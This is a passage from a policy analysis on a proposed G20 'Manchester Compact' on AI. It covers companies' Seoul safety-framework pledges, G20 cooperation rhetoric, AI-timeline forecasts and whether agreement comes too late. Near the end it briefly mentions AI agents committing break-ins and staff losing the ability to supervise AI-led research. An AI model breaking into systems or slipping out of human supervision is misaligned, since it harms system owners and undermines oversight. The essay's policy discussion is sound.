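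The Seoul summit produced the best test of a voluntary promise with a deadline. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, nine months later, and four more joined afterwards. Each framework was to explain how the company would measure severe risks and what it would do if a model became too dangerous. Twelve of the 20 companies had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. None of the twelve is Chinese, although China's Zhipu AI was among the first to sign.

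Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they could comply with little extra work. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had an effect on them. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

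The governments did worse than the companies. In Seoul they aimed to propose, by the Paris summit, thresholds at which an AI model's risks become severe. They agreed on no thresholds in Paris, and the summit's declaration was mostly about other subjects. If Burnham leaves the difficult definitions to a later meeting, the next host may prefer a different topic.

These summits suggest that the Manchester Compact could change what some companies do if it gives them a definite task and a date. Companies seem less likely to follow a rule that would lose them money. A large developer can easily publish a framework, but stopping its research agents could set it back by months.

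### Cooperation on paper

The G20's own record can look more encouraging. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge analysis of 71 official documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. The analysis found that the G20 never used the language of competition, race or rivalry when discussing AI governance, and that every presidency wrote about cooperation, including during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Turobov concludes that the G20 has deliberately kept AI governance separate from its members' other disputes.

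The 71 documents are part of a larger set of 327 from four international forums. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, used a language model to sort them by theme and then checked the quotations by hand. Their project's stated aim is to challenge the idea of an AI arms race. That is a reason to be careful about what they infer from the texts, though not to doubt what they found in them.

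The G20 works by consensus, so China or the United States would have blocked any sentence that called it a rival. The absence of such sentences is therefore to be expected whether or not the members cooperated. In October 2022 the United States cut China off from advanced AI chips. Less than six weeks later, both governments accepted another cooperative declaration in Bali, and the controls stayed in place.

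Indonesia's G20 presidency in 2022 promoted tourism chatbots that could switch to helping in a disaster, and India's in 2023 dealt with education and government decisions. Rivals can easily cooperate on these subjects, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the United States would slow down a laboratory in California if China slowed one down in Hangzhou.

Turobov accepts that practical collaboration may be limited, and that the documents hardly mention who owns AI or profits from it. He thinks the shared language is still useful because governments can return to it when relations improve. Turobov and colleagues add that countries can reach similar results with different rules, and that helping countries with technical skills can improve compliance more than punishing them. Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise would be this kind of help, though it would not make a government comply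 if it had decided not to.

### Whether November 2027 is too late

Even if members kept a voluntary agreement, it could come too late to matter. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which sharply shortened its forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

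The leaders meet in Manchester when about 90% of 2027 has passed. If such AI researchers arrive that year, and are equally likely to arrive on any day, the chance that they arrive before the summit is about 90%. The chance would be lower if the forecasters expect them towards the end of the year.

Demis Hassabis is more cautious. In October he expected artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). That would be late 2028 or 2029, a year or two after Manchester. He is also predicting a different milestone, since an AI could replace AI researchers before it could do everything else a person can.

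The evidence from inside the laboratories is inconclusive. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, and such estimates have wide margins of error. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October, and said about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, has since called AI's role in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

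There is a case that the compact will be too late even if the most aggressive forecast is wrong. A rule on human control is most useful before AI does most of a company's research, while the staff still understand the work and lose little by pausing it. AI's share of that work at Anthropic rose steeply in the six months to August, and the Manchester summit is almost twelve months away. Governments would then have to turn the text into rules. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. If the compact took half as long to put into practice, it would begin to bind companies in mid-2030.

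Burnham's supporters can reply that the work does not have to wait for the summit. G20 ministers often finish their texts months earlier. In 2019 they agreed the AI principles almost three weeks before the leaders welcomed them, and in 2026 they agreed their texts on technology in September for a summit in December. Britain could call the G20's digital ministers together in the spring and ask them to settle the definition of an incident, which companies could start using the next day.

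Interim standards would help in a similar way. AISI and its foreign counterparts could publish a first version of the reporting and testing rules early in 2027, and developers could follow it while diplomats were still arguing. The Seoul frameworks show that companies will sometimes act on such a request, especially if it comes with a deadline, but eight of the 20 companies had still published nothing ten months after theirs. An interim standard would work best for incident reports and drills, which place little burden on companies. A company that feared losing its lead would be unlikely to limit its research agents because of an interim standard.

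The leaders could also meet sooner. In March 2020 Saudi Arabia, which then had the presidency, called an extraordinary G20 summit on the pandemic by video, eight months before the regular one in Riyadh. The leaders announced that they were putting more than $5 trillion into the world economy, though much of that was national measures already under way. The meeting was quick to arrange because every government was facing the same emergency. Burnham could call a similar one on AI, but Trump and Xi would have to want to attend. In September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for their own meeting. They may prefer to continue without Britain.

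The Miami summit on 14 and 15 December is an even earlier opportunity. AI will be hard to avoid there. Global Governance Media's magazine for the summit has a promise of support for "super intelligence" on its cover and includes Xi's article *We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance*. Burnham could ask the leaders to give their officials one task, such as agreeing by the summer what counts as a serious incident. This would not create a new body, but Trump, as host, could keep it off the agenda.

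A serious accident might speed up agreement more than any of this. According to Kirton's summary, a review that South Africa commissioned of the G20's first cycle of presidencies found that crises are the main reason the group becomes effective. After an accident, leaders might accept in a fortnight what they had resisted for a year. Although the compact is intended to prevent such an accident, the possibility of one makes early drafting worthwhile. If officials have already agreed on definitions and a way to contact one another, leaders can adopt them quickly.

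An agreement in November 2027 would also have some value even if the shortest forecast were right. Governments would still need to hear about break-ins by AI agents, and probably more urgently. The delay would most weaken the rule on human control, because by then companies might be asking staff to supervise research that the staff could no longer follow.

### Signs that Britain will move faster

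Burnham's language has become more urgent. According to Enikos's summary of the Politico analysis, the week he appeared before the Liaison Committee he called it "unthinkable" how much more serious the issue had become in his four months in office. Some of his more technically minded colleagues were scornful of the remark on WhatsApp, presumably because they had expected the issue to become more serious. The summary also describes the timetable for an international agreement as suffocatingly tight.

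Barker writes that Burnham has committed to pushing for major safeguards before the Manchester summit. This goes further than promising to negotiate them there, and it fits his admission that governments might have to act before the summit. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the British government plans cyber-security reviews and legislation alongside the compact. Britain can pursue the reviews and legislation without the G20's consent.

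None of this sets a faster international timetable yet. By 4 December Britain had not announced an early meeting of leaders, a date for digital ministers to agree a text, or an interim standard for companies to follow. Its only commitment with a near deadline is AISI's paper on international standards, due before the Miami summit.
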